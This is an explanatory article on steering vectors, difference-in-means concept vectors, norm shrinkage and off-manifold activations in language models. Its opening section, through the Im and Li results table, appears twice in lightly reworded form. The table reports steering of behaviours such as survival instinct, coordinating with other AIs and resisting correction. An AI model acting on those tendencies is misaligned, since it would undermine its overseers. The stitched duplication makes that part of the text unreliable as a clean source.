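# Concepts that averaging misrepresents: circular, multi-cluster and nonlinear features in neural networks

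## What a mean vector keeps and what it discards

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, usually several thousand. This list is the token's activation at that layer. An activation is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so it has a length (its norm), a direction, and a distance from every other activation. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network encodes in these vectors, such as whether a sentence is happy or sad, or whether the model is about to refuse a request.

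Most language models today are transformers, in which the activation is a running total called the residual stream. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives the usual description, in which each layer adds to this total twice, once from its attention component, which carries information between tokens, and once from a small network that works on each token separately. Most work on concept vectors takes its activations from the residual stream.

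To get a vector for a concept, the simplest recipe is to collect n examples of it, record their activations x₁ to xₙ at one layer, and average them number by number:

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

This is the class mean, or centroid. Usually the researcher also averages a set of examples without the concept and subtracts one mean from the other. The result is the difference-in-means vector:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

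Adding it to an activation h while the model runs, with a number α for the strength, gives

h′ = h + αv

and this is the standard form of steering, which means changing a model's activations in order to change its output. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, offer a typical case. They wrote 100 pairs of short sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", took the activation at the last word of each, averaged the 100 differences, and scaled the result to length one. Added during generation, the vector shifted what the model wrote towards happiness or, with a negative α, towards sadness.

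Steering changes a network's activations, while probing reads information from them. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that a researcher trains to predict a property from an activation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) stresses that success at one does not guarantee success at the other, since a probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses.

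The hypothesis in their title is the usual justification for treating a concept as one vector. In the form that *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts as a working assumption, each concept i has a fixed direction φᵢ, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present:

x = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + f₃φ₃ + …

If that holds, it is easy to see why averaging should work. The difference in means is then the same sum, with each strength fᵢ replaced by its average among the positive examples minus its average among the negative ones. Every concept that is equally common on both sides drops out. If only one concept differs, what remains is a multiple of its direction. (If happy sentences in the sample also happen to be shorter, the direction for length stays in as well.)

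Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them linearly. The strong version has known counterexamples, including days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can treat any nonlinear feature as an exception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings.

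### The case for the mean

Of all the single points that could stand in for n examples, their mean μ has the smallest total squared distance to them. This holds without any assumptions about neural networks. For any point c, the sum of squared distances to the examples equals the same sum measured from μ, plus n times the squared distance between c and μ. That extra term is zero only when c is μ.

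Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, base their argument for the difference in means on this fact. They use contrastive pairs, in which the same question is followed once by an answer that shows some behaviour and once by an answer that does not. They begin with an ideal case in which each positive activation equals its negative partner plus a constant vector v*. Every difference is then v*, so the mean of the differences recovers both the direction and the length of v* exactly.

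They then drop the ideal case and prove that, for any distribution of pairs, the fixed vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² is the mean of the differences. The function is convex, so its minimum is where the gradient, 2v minus twice the average difference, is zero, which happens only when v equals the average difference. But the theorem also holds when the differences point in widely different directions, and then even the best fixed vector may be a poor one. The minimised error is also a distance between activations, which does not measure how much the vector changes what the model writes.

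Two other methods fail to recover v* even in the ideal case. One takes the first principal component, the direction along which a set of points varies most. The differences have no such direction, because they are all identical. The activations themselves vary, but their first principal component reflects whatever varies most across the questions, and in Im and Li's illustration it is nearly perpendicular to v*. The other method trains a classifier to tell positive from negative activations and uses its weights as the vector. If the weights start at zero, the first training step points exactly along the difference in means. Later steps can move the weights away from that direction, and their final length need not match that of v*.

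Im and Li compared these methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, all at layer 13. The left half of the table gives the average probability (%) that the steered model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The right half gives the change in that probability, in percentage points, only for questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | Principal component of differences | Classifier | Already positive: mean difference | Already positive: classifier |
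|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.91 | 46.73 | 41.71 | −9.07 | +8.75 |
| Accepting correction | 85.74 | 64.32 | 79.45 | −44.44 | +10.71 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 65.09 | 50.75 | 54.01 | −6.61 | +12.36 |
| Refusal | 87.52 | 64.46 | 79.19 | −33.53 | +2.61 |
| Self-awareness | 64.85 | 36.19 | 40.26 | −20.82 | +1.44 |
| Survival instinct | 61.65 | 54.53 | 43.10 | −53.25 | +7.35 |
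| Wealth seeking | 63.82 | 53.71 | 55.82 | −23.98 | +9.78 |

The mean difference came first on all seven. On open-ended questions, which GPT-4 scored, it came first on four and the classifier came first on the other three. One of the classifier's leads was wide, at 7.58 points to 2.28 on accepting correction.

The vectors in the left half differed in length as well as direction, so I would not use it to judge the directions alone. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length one and allowed multipliers of at most 3, and they attribute the classifier's shortfall to its small scale.

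## What a mean vector keeps and what it discards

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, usually several thousand, for every token. This list is the token's activation at that layer. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, so it has a length (its norm), a direction, and a distance from every other activation. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network encodes in these vectors, such as whether a sentence is happy or sad, or whether the model is about to refuse a request.

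Most language models today are transformers, in which the activation is a running total called the residual stream. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives the usual description, in which each layer adds to this total twice, once from an attention component that carries information between tokens and once from a small network that works on each token separately. Most work on concept vectors takes its activations from the residual stream.

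To get a vector for a concept, the simplest recipe is to collect n examples of it, record their activations x₁ to xₙ at one layer, and average them number by number:

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

This is the class mean, or centroid. Usually the researcher also averages a set of examples without the concept and subtracts one mean from the other. The result is the difference-in-means vector:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

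Adding it to an activation h while the model runs, with a number α for the strength, gives

h′ = h + αv

and this is the standard form of steering, which means changing a model's activations in order to change its output. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, offer a typical case. They generated 100 pairs of short sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", took the activation at the last token of each, averaged the 100 differences, and scaled the result to length one. When they added the vector during generation, the model's text shifted towards happiness or, with a negative α, towards sadness.

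Steering changes a network's activations. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that a researcher trains to predict a property from an activation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) stresses that success at one does not guarantee success at the other, since a probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses.

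The hypothesis in their title is the usual justification for treating a concept as one vector. In the form that *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts as a working assumption, each concept i has a fixed direction φᵢ, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present:

x = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + f₃φ₃ + …

If that holds, it is easy to see why averaging should work. The difference in means is then the same sum, with each strength fᵢ replaced by its average among the positive examples minus its average among the negative ones. Every concept that is equally strong on both sides drops out. If only one concept differs, what remains is a multiple of its direction. (If the happy sentences in the sample also happen to be shorter, the direction for length stays in as well.)

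Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some of them linearly. The strong version has known counterexamples, including days of the week, which are represented on a circle, and numbers, which are represented on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which features are linear, so any counterexample can be treated as an exception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings.

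### The case for the mean

Without any assumption about the network, the mean μ of n examples is the single point with the smallest total squared distance to them. For any other point c, the total is larger by n times the squared distance between c and μ.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, base their argument for the difference in means on the same fact. Each contrastive pair in their data is one question with two answers, one that shows some behaviour and one that does not. They begin with an ideal case in which each positive activation equals its negative partner plus a constant vector v*. Every difference is then v*, so the mean difference recovers both the direction and the length of v* exactly.

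They then prove, without assuming the ideal case, that for any distribution of pairs, the fixed vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² is the mean of the differences. The gradient is 2v minus twice the average difference, so it is zero only when v equals that average, and this is the minimum because the function is convex. However, the theorem holds even when the differences point in many directions, and in that case the best fixed vector may still be a poor one. It also measures success by distance between activations, which is different from a change in what the model writes.

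Other methods can fail to recover v* even in the ideal case. One uses the first principal component, the direction along which a set of points varies most. In the ideal case the differences are identical, so they have no such direction. The activations themselves do vary, but in Im and Li's illustration the direction in which they vary most across the questions is nearly perpendicular to v*. Another method trains a classifier to tell positive from negative activations and uses its weights as the vector. If the weights start at zero, the first training step points exactly along the difference in means, but later steps can move the weights away from that direction, and their final length need not match that of v*.

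Im and Li compared these methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, all at layer 13. The left half of the table gives the average probability (%) that the steered model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The right half gives the change in that probability, in percentage points, on only the questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | Principal component of differences | Classifier | Already positive: mean difference | Already positive: classifier |
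|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.91 | 46.73 | 41.71 | −9.07 | +8.75 |
| Accepting correction | 85.74 | 64.32 | 79.45 | −44.44 | +10.71 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 65.09 | 50.75 | 54.01 | −6.61 | +12.36 |
| Refusal | 87.52 | 64.46 | 79.19 | −33.53 | +2.61 |
| Self-awareness | 64.85 | 36.19 | 40.26 | −20.82 | +1.44 |
| Survival instinct | 61.65 | 54.53 | 43.10 | −53.25 | +7.35 |
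| Wealth seeking | 63.82 | 53.71 | 55.82 | −23.98 | +9.78 |

The mean difference came first on all seven. When GPT-4 scored answers to open-ended questions, the mean difference came first on four and the classifier on the other three, with a wide lead on accepting correction (7.58 points to 2.28).

The mean difference's advantage may not come from a better direction, because the vectors also differed in length. Im and Li scaled the principal components to length one and allowed multipliers of at most 3, and they attribute the classifier's weaker results to its small scale. Other work suggests that the classifier's direction is usually close to that of the mean difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular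 ones. It averaged 0.98 or more for compassion in two models and 0.94 for honesty in one of them. It was lower, at 0.80, for honesty in the other model, where the two classes overlapped more.

The evidence on principal components conflicts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that principal components and mean differences had statistically equivalent effects on behaviour in almost every test, including one where the two vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart. This is surprising, but it could also happen if both vectors had very little effect.

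The mean looks worse in the right half of the table. A vector that moves negative examples to where the positive ones are will also move positive examples the same distance further in that direction, and Im and Li's objective does not penalise this.

### The common offset

So far the mean has appeared only in differences. A raw class mean, with nothing subtracted, is a much worse concept vector, because activations are not scattered evenly around zero. They share a large common offset. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wrote each activation as a sum of three parts:

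xᵢ = αᵢf + b + noise

where f is the concept, αᵢ its strength in example i, and b the offset that every activation shares. Averaging many examples removes the noise, provided it is independent and centred on zero, and leaves αf + b, with α now the average strength. If b is long and f short, the class mean is mostly b. Suppose b has length 10 and two concepts each add a part of length 1, perpendicular to b and to each other. The two raw means then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, although the concepts have nothing in common.

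Mean-centring estimates the offset b by averaging activations over a broad sample of ordinary text, then subtracts it. Jorgensen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL with 200 generated stories in each of three genres, listing the vocabulary items that best matched each genre's vector. Without centring, the top five for fantasy, science fiction and sports were identical: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the matches included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, they used averaged activations to trigger simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. Centring at layer 15 raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. It did not help at every layer, and the offset was much smaller in the two Llama 2 models they measured.

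All the stories came from one model answering one prompt template, so whatever style they share besides genre stays in the noise term after averaging. Subtracting the mean of ordinary text does not remove it either. Closely matched pairs, like those of Zeng and colleagues, deal with this better.

Few people now apply mean-centring to steering as a separate step, because subtracting one mean from another already cancels b, which is in both. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had no matched negative examples for behaviours such as backtracking in a chain of reasoning, so they used their whole dataset as the negative set, which amounts to mean-centring.

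The offset still causes trouble wherever researchers compare raw means or raw activations by angle. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes how the centroids from clustering uncentred activations all contain the offset and so look alike. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) studies how a model represents demographic groups. The activations for 169 groups pointed in nearly the same direction, scoring 0.950 on a measure of alignment that runs from 0 to 1. Centring raised the overall correlation with survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, centre before every geometric measurement they report.

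### Spread and shape

Centring subtracts the same mean vector from every activation, so it preserves the distances between them and any other information the mean doesn't capture.

The simplest thing a mean vector discards is spread. The mean of the paired differences can be the same vector whether the individual differences all agree with it or scatter widely around it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this spread in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 behaviour datasets. In the datasets that responded best to steering, the individual differences pointed in much the same direction as their mean. In those that responded worst, the differences were widely scattered, and some were perpendicular to the mean. Steering worked on average, but it moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all test samples.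 That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

With 200 to 500 training examples, vectors from different random samples already had a cosine similarity above 0.99, so more data would not have helped much. The mean was well estimated but was a poor summary of what it averaged. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) suggests that a single fixed shift is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly.

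Shape matters even more, as three two-dimensional examples show. In each, the class mean is (0, 0).

- A tight blob: every example lies within 0.1 of the mean.
- A ring: the examples lie evenly around a circle of radius 1.
- Two separate groups: half the examples lie close to (1, 0) and half close to (−1, 0).

The mean of the blob is a reasonable approximation of any example in it. The mean of the ring is at distance 1 from every example, and the mean of the two groups lies midway between them, where there are no examples. Reporting the spread as well as the mean does not distinguish the ring from the two groups, because the average squared distance to the mean is about 1 in both.

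The days of the week lie on a ring in some language models, and the examples of other concepts form several clusters. In both cases, the vectors point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, so their mean is shorter than the individual vectors.

A difference in means can fail completely here. Suppose the negative examples form a tight cluster at (0, 0) and the positive examples lie on the ring. The two means coincide, so the difference vector is zero and steering with it does nothing, even though a threshold of half a unit from the centre would separate the classes perfectly. Steering by moving an activation to the positive class mean also fails, because it puts the activation at the centre, where there are no examples of the concept.

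## Why an average is shorter than the vectors it averages

Every point on the ring has length 1, but their mean has length 0. This is an extreme case of norm shrinkage, the loss of length from averaging vectors that point in different directions.

To find out how much length an average loses, write each example as the mean plus a deviation, xᵢ = μ + dᵢ. Its squared length is

‖xᵢ‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·dᵢ + ‖dᵢ‖²

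Now average both sides over all the examples. The deviations average to zero, so the middle term disappears:

average of ‖xᵢ‖² = ‖μ‖² + average of ‖dᵢ‖²

The last term is the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. The squared length of the mean therefore equals the average squared length of the examples minus their total variance. This holds for a whole population as well as for a sample.

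Examples can vary in length as well as direction. To isolate the effect of direction, suppose that all n examples have length 1. The squared length of their mean is then the sum of all n² dot products between examples, divided by n². In n of these products a vector meets itself, which gives 1. The other n(n − 1) are cosines between different vectors, and if their average is c, then

‖μ‖² = (n + n(n − 1)c) / n² = c + (1 − c)/n

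With c = 0.25 and n = 100, the mean has length √0.2575, or about 0.51. Collecting more examples barely changes this, because the second term is already close to zero and the length can't fall below √c, which is 0.5.

The mean's length also measures how well the mean represents the direction of its examples. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between an example and the mean equals this length, ‖μ‖. In this case it is about 0.5, so a typical example points roughly 60 degrees away from the mean.

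### Averages on a circle

Suppose points are spread evenly over an arc of a circle with radius 1, extending an angle a to either side of the arc's middle. Their sideways components cancel, so the mean lies on the line from the centre to the middle of the arc. Its length is the average of cos θ for θ between −a and a, which is sin(a)/a with a in radians. For a short arc, the mean is only slightly shorter than the radius, with length 0.95 when a is 30 degrees. The length falls to 0.64 for a half circle and zero for the full circle.

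On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of two points is at a distance from the centre equal to the cosine of half the angle between them. Some models place the days of the week on a ring like this. With seven evenly spaced days, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart. The midpoint of two days is 0.90 from the centre if they are one step apart, 0.62 if they are two steps apart, and 0.22 if they are three steps apart. The mean of all seven days is the centre itself.

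The midpoint of Monday and Wednesday still points exactly towards Tuesday, so stretching it away from the centre would recover Tuesday's position. This doesn't work for the mean of all seven days, which lies at the centre and so has no direction.

The length of a class mean on this ring also depends on how much of the circle the class covers, regardless of how strongly the model represents the class. The mean of Saturday and Sunday lies at radius 0.90, while the mean of Monday to Friday, which span more of the circle, lies at 0.36.

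### Random vectors in many dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, the average of unrelated vectors is much shorter than the vectors themselves. Suppose each vector has 4,096 coordinates, the width of the residual stream in Llama 2 7B, and each coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length is a sum of 4,096 squares that each average 1, so nearly every vector has a length close to 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging 100 of them divides the variance of each coordinate by 100, and the length falls to about 6.4. The earlier formula gives the same result with c = 0, because random vectors in this many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

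Researchers ran into this problem years ago with image generators, many of which turn a random vector, called a latent, into an image. In training, these generators receive only latents of roughly the typical length. Averaging two latents is an obvious way to blend their images, but *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) points out that the midpoint of two Gaussian latents is shorter than its endpoints by a factor of √2. In 4,096 dimensions, the midpoint has a length of about 45, more than 25 standard deviations below the typical 64. *Non-Parametric Priors For Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that the mismatch gets worse as the number of dimensions grows.

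In 2016 White proposed spherical interpolation, which moves from one latent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. For two vectors p₁ and p₂ of length 1 with an angle θ between them, the point a fraction t of the way along is

[sin((1 − t)θ) p₁ + sin(tθ) p₂] / sin θ

At the halfway point, this is the ordinary midpoint divided by cos(θ/2), which exactly undoes the shrinkage.

*Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) showed that spherical interpolation still does not reproduce the exact distribution of lengths in the training latents, and proposed a matched interpolation that does. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* objected that moving along arcs gives up simple vector arithmetic, and looked for a fix that keeps straight lines. Spherical interpolation also handles only two vectors at a time. *Linear combinations of latents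 in generative models* (2024) proposed a correction that gives a weighted sum of any number of latents the same distribution as the latents themselves. For independent Gaussian latents centred on zero, the correction divides the weighted sum by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 100 equal weights, this multiplies the mean by 10 and brings its length from 6.4 back to 64.

### How the shared offset hides the loss

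The common offset b in language model activations is the same in every example, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Averaging shrinks only the part that differs between examples, so a raw class mean can be almost as long as its examples even when it has lost most of what distinguishes them.

For example, let the offset b have length 10, and give each of 100 examples its own part of length 3, perpendicular to b and to the other examples' parts. Each activation then has length √109, or about 10.44. In the mean, the offset still has length 10, but the individual parts average to a vector of length 0.3, so the total length is about 10.00. The mean is only 4% shorter than the activations, even though the individual parts have shrunk by 90%. It is therefore better to subtract the offset before measuring the loss.

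Averaging is meant to cause some of this loss. Removing the parts that differ between vectors improves the mean if those parts are noise, but loses the concept if they are the concept's own values, such as positions on a ring. The mean has the same length in both cases, so its length does not show which has happened.

Rescaling the mean to a normal length can make things worse. In *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, Landolsi and Kahl (2025) ran an image generator in reverse to recover latents from real pictures of tree frogs. They averaged the latents of 2 to 96 pictures and generated new images from the averages. As the number of pictures grew, plain averages soon gave washed-out images. Rescaled averages worked when few pictures were averaged but broke down when many were.

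They traced the breakdown to a small offset that the recovered latents share. Averaging N latents leaves the offset unchanged but divides the length of the random part by √N. Rescaling then multiplies both by roughly √N, which returns the random part to about its original length and enlarges the offset. In 4,096 dimensions, an offset of length 3.2 is 5% of the length of a typical latent. Averaging 100 latents and rescaling the result to length 64 increases the offset's length to about 29.

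In two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the offset that Landolsi and Kahl measured grew roughly in proportion to √N. The breakdown also occurred with images that the generator had made from random latents, so it did not happen merely because photographs of frogs are unusual inputs. Their remedy splits each latent into an offset and a random part, averages the offsets, and rescales only the random part. They did not test language models, but the same arithmetic applies to stretching a class mean to the length of a typical activation.

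Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, compared class means with the examples they average. Each class consists of all occurrences of one token in a random 1% of the sentences in a corpus of books. The values below come from layer 6 of BERT, an early transformer. The last column gives the length of the mean divided by the root-mean-square length of the examples.

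| Token | Average squared length | Squared length of mean | Total variance | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "once" | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 | 0.70 |
| "winked" | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 | 0.91 |

The vectors for the two tokens are about equally long, but those for "once" vary more across contexts, so their mean is shorter. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found the same trade-off in the middle layers of six models. Average squared length differed little between tokens, so the tokens with more variance had shorter means.

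These means include the shared offset, so the parts specific to each token may have shrunk more than the ratios indicate. No one seems to have published comparable figures for the class means of concepts such as happiness or refusal.

### Cancellation in steering vectors

Cancellation should be easier to see in a steering vector made from a difference in means, because it contains no common offset. In his thesis, Braun measured cancellation for the 36 behaviour datasets that he and his colleagues had used to study reliability in Llama 2 7B Chat. For 500 pairs per dataset at layer 13, he divided the length of each pair's difference by the length of the mean difference, which is the steering vector.

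The average of this ratio is never below 1, because the length of the mean vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors (a case of Jensen's inequality). It was near 2 for the datasets that responded best to steering, so the steering vector was about half as long as a typical difference. It was above 4 for the datasets that responded worst, so the steering vector was less than a quarter as long.

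The individual differences had broadly similar lengths across datasets, though they were somewhat longer in the datasets that steered well. Within each dataset their lengths varied little, so the formula for vectors of equal length applies approximately. It gives an average cosine between pairs of differences of about 0.25 in the best datasets and less than about 0.06 in the worst. Even the steering vectors that work well are therefore averages of differences that mostly point in quite different directions.

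Low agreement also makes the direction of the mean slower to settle. If c is the average cosine between pairs, the cosine between a mean of n examples and the mean of the whole population is approximately

√(c / (c + (1 − c)/n))

With ten examples, this gives about 0.88 for c = 0.25 but only 0.63 for c = 0.0625. Similarly, Braun found that the vectors generally stabilized with fewer examples on datasets where steering worked well.

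He measured agreement as the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. Across the 36 datasets, agreement had a statistically significant Spearman (rank) correlation with all three of his measures of success: the dataset's steerability rank, the average effect per sample, and the share of samples that moved in the wrong direction. The gap between the two classes along the steering direction, divided by their spread, also predicted all three.

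Part of this relationship could come from length alone. Braun added each vector at its own length, and his steerability score measures how much the model's preference changes per multiple of that vector. Datasets with more cancellation therefore got shorter vectors, which would have a smaller effect even if their direction were perfect. However, length doesn't easily explain why more samples moved the wrong way, since shortening a vector should weaken its effect, not reverse it.

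Closer agreement among the differences does not guarantee better steering. In the standard setup, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer at the end. Braun and colleagues also tried prompts that began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, with no answer attached. The differences then agreed much more closely. For most datasets, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, which by the formula above requires an average pairwise cosine of roughly 0.5 or more. But these vectors did not steer clearly better than the others. Across the seven types of prompt they tested, steering moved between 29% and 43% of samples in the wrong direction.

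A likely reason is that each dataset used the same pair of instructions throughout. The difference between the two instructions is then present in every pair, so it remains after averaging like any other shared offset, even if it has little to do with the behaviour. High agreement shows that the differences have something in common, but that may not be the concept.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no significant correlation between the separation of positive and negative training data and steering success across 50 behaviours (Pearson −0.045, p = 0.756; Spearman −0.122, p = 0.397). This doesn't contradict Braun's result on agreement, because two classes can be far apart on average whether or not the individual differences agree. It is also unclear what the study measured, because it uses "separation" in some places for the distance between activations and in others for how strongly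 the training texts express the trait.

### How much activations vary in length

The formula for vectors of equal length approximates raw activations well only if their lengths are similar. Two papers from 2026 used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average) to measure how much the lengths vary.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) recorded activations three-quarters of the way through seven models, on ten collections of text including news, code, stories and scientific papers. The table gives the coefficient of variation averaged over the ten collections.

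| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

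How much activation lengths vary depends heavily on which tokens are included. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a far longer activation than the rest, so the spread is huge when all positions are pooled, even though lengths are fairly stable at most later positions.

Gemma is the exception at the last prompt token, where its coefficient ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the cause is Gemma's architecture, which normalises each component's output before adding it to the residual stream.

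Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found much less variation in length in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*. They measured the last-token activation in every layer of eight models for 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Outside the first three layers, the coefficient was at most 8.5% in their four main models. It was between 5.4% and 12.8% in Gemma-2-2B and reached 14.6% in one layer of GPT-OSS-20B.

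Aparin and Gaintseva also tested TruthfulQA and found 51.5% for their Gemma model, so the choice of text does not explain the gap between the two Gemma results. Their model was larger and tuned to follow instructions, and they measured at the end of the question, whereas Dalili and colleagues measured at the end of the answer. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap. The architecture alone probably does not explain it, since both models belong to the Gemma 2 family.

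How unusual a shortened vector is depends on how much vector lengths vary in the model. If their coefficient of variation is 8%, a vector half the average length is more than six standard deviations below the average. In Gemma-2-9B-it, at the last prompt token, such a vector is less than one standard deviation below the average.

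## When a class mean lies where no real activation lies

A class mean can have a normal length and still be unlike any activation that the model produces. Researchers often describe this problem using an activation manifold, a curved, low-dimensional set that they assume the model's natural activations lie near. A vector away from that set is called off-manifold. In practice, "off-manifold" can mean that a vector has low probability density, has an unusual length, or makes later layers behave abnormally.

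A mean can lie where the density is highest and still be far from almost every sample. In the Gaussian with 4,096 independent coordinates, the density at the mean is about 10⁸⁸⁹ times the density at a typical sample. Yet almost every sample has a length close to 64, so the mean's length of zero is about 90 standard deviations below the typical length. Essentially no samples fall near the mean because there is vastly more volume at a distance of 64 than close to the centre.

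The ring shows the reverse. Suppose its examples share an offset of length 10, perpendicular to the plane of the ring. Each example then has a length of about 10.05. The class mean has a length of 10, which is close to theirs, but the density of examples at the mean is zero.

### Testing where a vector lies

The most direct test measures the distance from a vector to the nearest recorded activation and compares it with the same distance for a new real activation. This works on a clean ring, where a new example usually has a close neighbour and the centre is at distance 1 from every point on the ring. It fails on the Gaussian. Two samples are about 90 apart, but the mean is only 64 from each sample, so by this test the mean looks more like a real activation than a new sample does.

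A real concept may combine the two cases, with its values on a ring in one plane and unrelated variation in thousands of other dimensions. If the ring has radius 1 and the unrelated part of each activation has length s, the class mean is √(1 + s²) from every example, while two examples at the same position on the ring are √2·s apart. The mean therefore looks isolated only if s is less than 1. Projecting the activations onto the ring's plane would solve this, but it requires already knowing the plane.

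Another option is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector x is from the mean μ of a set, scaled by how much the set varies in each direction:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix. This test is poorly suited to class means. If μ is the class mean, its distance is zero whatever the class's shape. If μ is the mean of all activations, the class mean is never further from it than the class's examples are on average, for the same reason that a mean vector is never longer than its examples are on average. Also flagging unusually small distances would catch the centre of the ring, but it would also catch the mean of an ordinary Gaussian.

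Researchers can also train a model to compress and rebuild activations, and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that a vector is unlike the training data. The result depends on the model. Principal component analysis, which is linear, always rebuilds the mean of its training data perfectly. A nonlinear model that compresses each point on the ring to an angle would rebuild the centre as some point on the ring, with an error of 1.

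### Activation plateaus

A researcher can change a vector slightly and see how much the model's output changes, rather than asking where the vector lies. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their lengths fixed. With real activations, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat region an activation plateau, and found none for vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

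In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated between real activations. They took the activations A and B at the last token of two prompts, just after the first layer, and replaced A with A + t(B − A) for 50 values of t between 0 and 1. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". For dissimilar pairs like this, the output stayed almost constant as t increased, then jumped, then stayed almost constant again. For similar pairs, such as prompts with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. They concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions with sharp boundaries.

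On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump in output was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In untrained models, the output changed almost linearly. Results were similar in several other model families but not in Gemma.

The jump often comes near the middle of the path, so the midpoint of two dissimilar activations can lie close to a boundary, where a small change has a large effect on the output. This is a bad place for an average, but the mean of hundreds of activations wouldn't necessarily lie near a boundary too.

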